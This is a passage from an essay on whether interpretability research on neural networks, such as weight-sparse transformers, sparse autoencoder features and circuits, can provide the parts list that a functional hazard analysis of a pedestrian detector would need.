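Developers could avoid some of these difficulties by training the network to be easier to divide. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit had only a few connections, which pushed the model towards keeping separate tasks in separate places.

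The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they removed as many units as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks needed only nine connections. One unit detected that a quotation mark was present, another recorded which kind it was, and an attention head copied that information to the end of the string. Deleting the circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task, and keeping only the circuit preserved it.

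Another circuit allowed the researchers to predict failures. The model had to close a list of numbers with one bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. It estimated the nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Suppose it treats an average above 0.15 as a nested list. Two open brackets in ten symbols give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so the model can tell the two cases apart. But two open brackets in 20 symbols also give 0.1, and the model closes the nested list with one bracket instead of two. The researchers confirmed this predicted error on long lists, which also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. They also made the sparse model fail by putting a stray bracket in an earlier comment.

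This is very close to what a hazard analyst does with a conventional function. Anyone who knows that a part averages its input can apply the guide word "more" to that input and predict, without having observed the failure, that extra text will dilute the signal.

Even these parts were connected to the rest of the model. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit had 41 connections to it, and the task used nine of them. The components of the bracket circuit had 283, and some smaller contributors added another 1,217. The researchers thought they could probably understand the first circuit without knowing the task in advance, but not the second. They chose the circuits they examined in detail because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work.

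Another obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect the method to work for the most capable models. A pedestrian detector is much smaller, so its developers might be able to train a sparse version. But if the ordinary detector took 0.05 seconds per image, a sparse version that needed 100 times the computation could take 5 seconds on the same processor, and the car would travel 75 metres in that time.

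Later work supports the central finding. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in a sparse model one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models. Whether a network has usable parts therefore depends partly on how developers train it.

### Parts after retraining

In conventional software, changing the function that scales images does not change the tracking code. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that learned systems lack this protection, a problem they summed up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If developers add the camera's exposure setting as an input and retrain the detector, the weights on all its other inputs may change too. Sculley and colleagues based this argument on engineering experience,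 at a time when researchers could not yet compare the insides of large networks.

More recent studies measure how much of the structure reappears after retraining, but most retrain only the autoencoder, not the network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random initialization. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) made similar comparisons with dictionaries of other sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2.

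| Study | Features in the dictionary | Share that reappeared |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 92% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 | about 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | about 131,000 | 30% |

The studies used different networks and different rules for matching features, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, larger dictionaries tend to match each other less closely, and an analyst would need a large dictionary to get a feature for anything as specific as a wheelchair.

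More encouragingly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing features that reappeared in nearly every run damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many that almost never reappeared. These unstable features also occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, although each dictionary divided that region differently. This resembles the earlier example of upright shapes and wheels, where two networks contained the same information but combined it in different units.

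The unstable features also tended to be less frequent. They were active on 0.18% of words on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Many responded only to punctuation or word fragments, which may not matter much. But if the same pattern holds for images, dictionaries will be least consistent about rare sights, which are the most likely to be missing from the developers' tests.

Circuits can be more repeatable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method that searches for the circuit behind each category of image. Across 40 runs of the search, pairs of circuits for the same category overlapped by 97% on average. All the runs used the same network, so the result shows that the search is reliable but doesn't show whether a retrained network would contain the same circuit.

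There is less evidence on retraining the network itself. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four small language models trained in the same way from different random starting points. Their large-scale structure was very similar, but they differed in details that the researchers did not trace to a cause. Broad similarity might let an analyst reuse a diagram with a few large boxes after each monthly update, but it would not guarantee that the new detector still recognises wheelchairs in the same way, or that it recognises them at all.

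### Explaining a failure and listing parts in advance

Most of this research starts from a behaviour chosen in advance. *NeuReasoner* (2026), for example, starts with known kinds of reasoning failure in a language model and identifies the clusters of neurons that contribute most to each. The developers of the braking system could use such a method after a crash to learn more than they could from a test result alone. If they found that the detector relied on visible legs, they could collect images of people whose legs are hidden.

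A hazard analyst has to work in the other direction, from a list of parts to failures that have not happened. Any computation missing from the list is a gap in the analysis, like the aircraft function left off the diagram. A feature's absence from a dictionary is also poor evidence that the network lacks it. Suppose the detector represents wheelchairs, and each dictionary has a 30% chance of including that feature. Five independent dictionaries would all miss it 17% of the time, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that the detector cannot recognise wheelchairs.

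Even a complete list of a network's pieces would be hard to use in an FHA. With three kinds of failure for each of the 10,000 pieces in Bushnaq and colleagues' small model, the FHA would need 30,000 entries. At five minutes each, they would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The pieces also form about 50 million pairs, any of which might interact. Software could fill in many of the entries, but the analyst would still have to connect them to events on the road. Grouping the pieces into larger parts would shorten the list. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for this, but they did not tune it carefully and rarely used the groups.

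Sceptics doubt that such a list is the right goal. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* points out that meteorologists do not predict the weather by following each molecule, and argues that complex systems call for higher-level descriptions. Gao and colleagues also accept that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits. But meteorologists do use parts, such as fronts and storms, that behave in recognisable ways. Hazard analysts need parts at that level of description, and nobody has yet shown that a pedestrian detector has them.

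Two 2025 papers come close to combining the two fields, though neither traces a component's failure to a loss. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* contrasts networks with aeroplanes, whose wings and wheels have clear roles, and describes a way to label a network's components automatically from the image patches that activate them most. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues, with safety-critical uses in mind, extracted rules from neurons' activity and found them more precise than earlier studies had.

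*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) treats the processes inside a model as a separate research area and looks for hazards in the surrounding system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites templates for using interpretability in a safety case. But a safety case is an argument that developers have controlled the hazards, so someone must already have identified them.

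No published hazard analysis appears to take its list of parts from interpretability research. The trial proposed for comparing STPA with older methods could test whether such a list would help if half of the teams also received a dictionary of the detector's features. If those teams more often predicted that the detector misses wheelchair users, without raising many more false alarms, the features would have helped them find a hazard before it caused harm.
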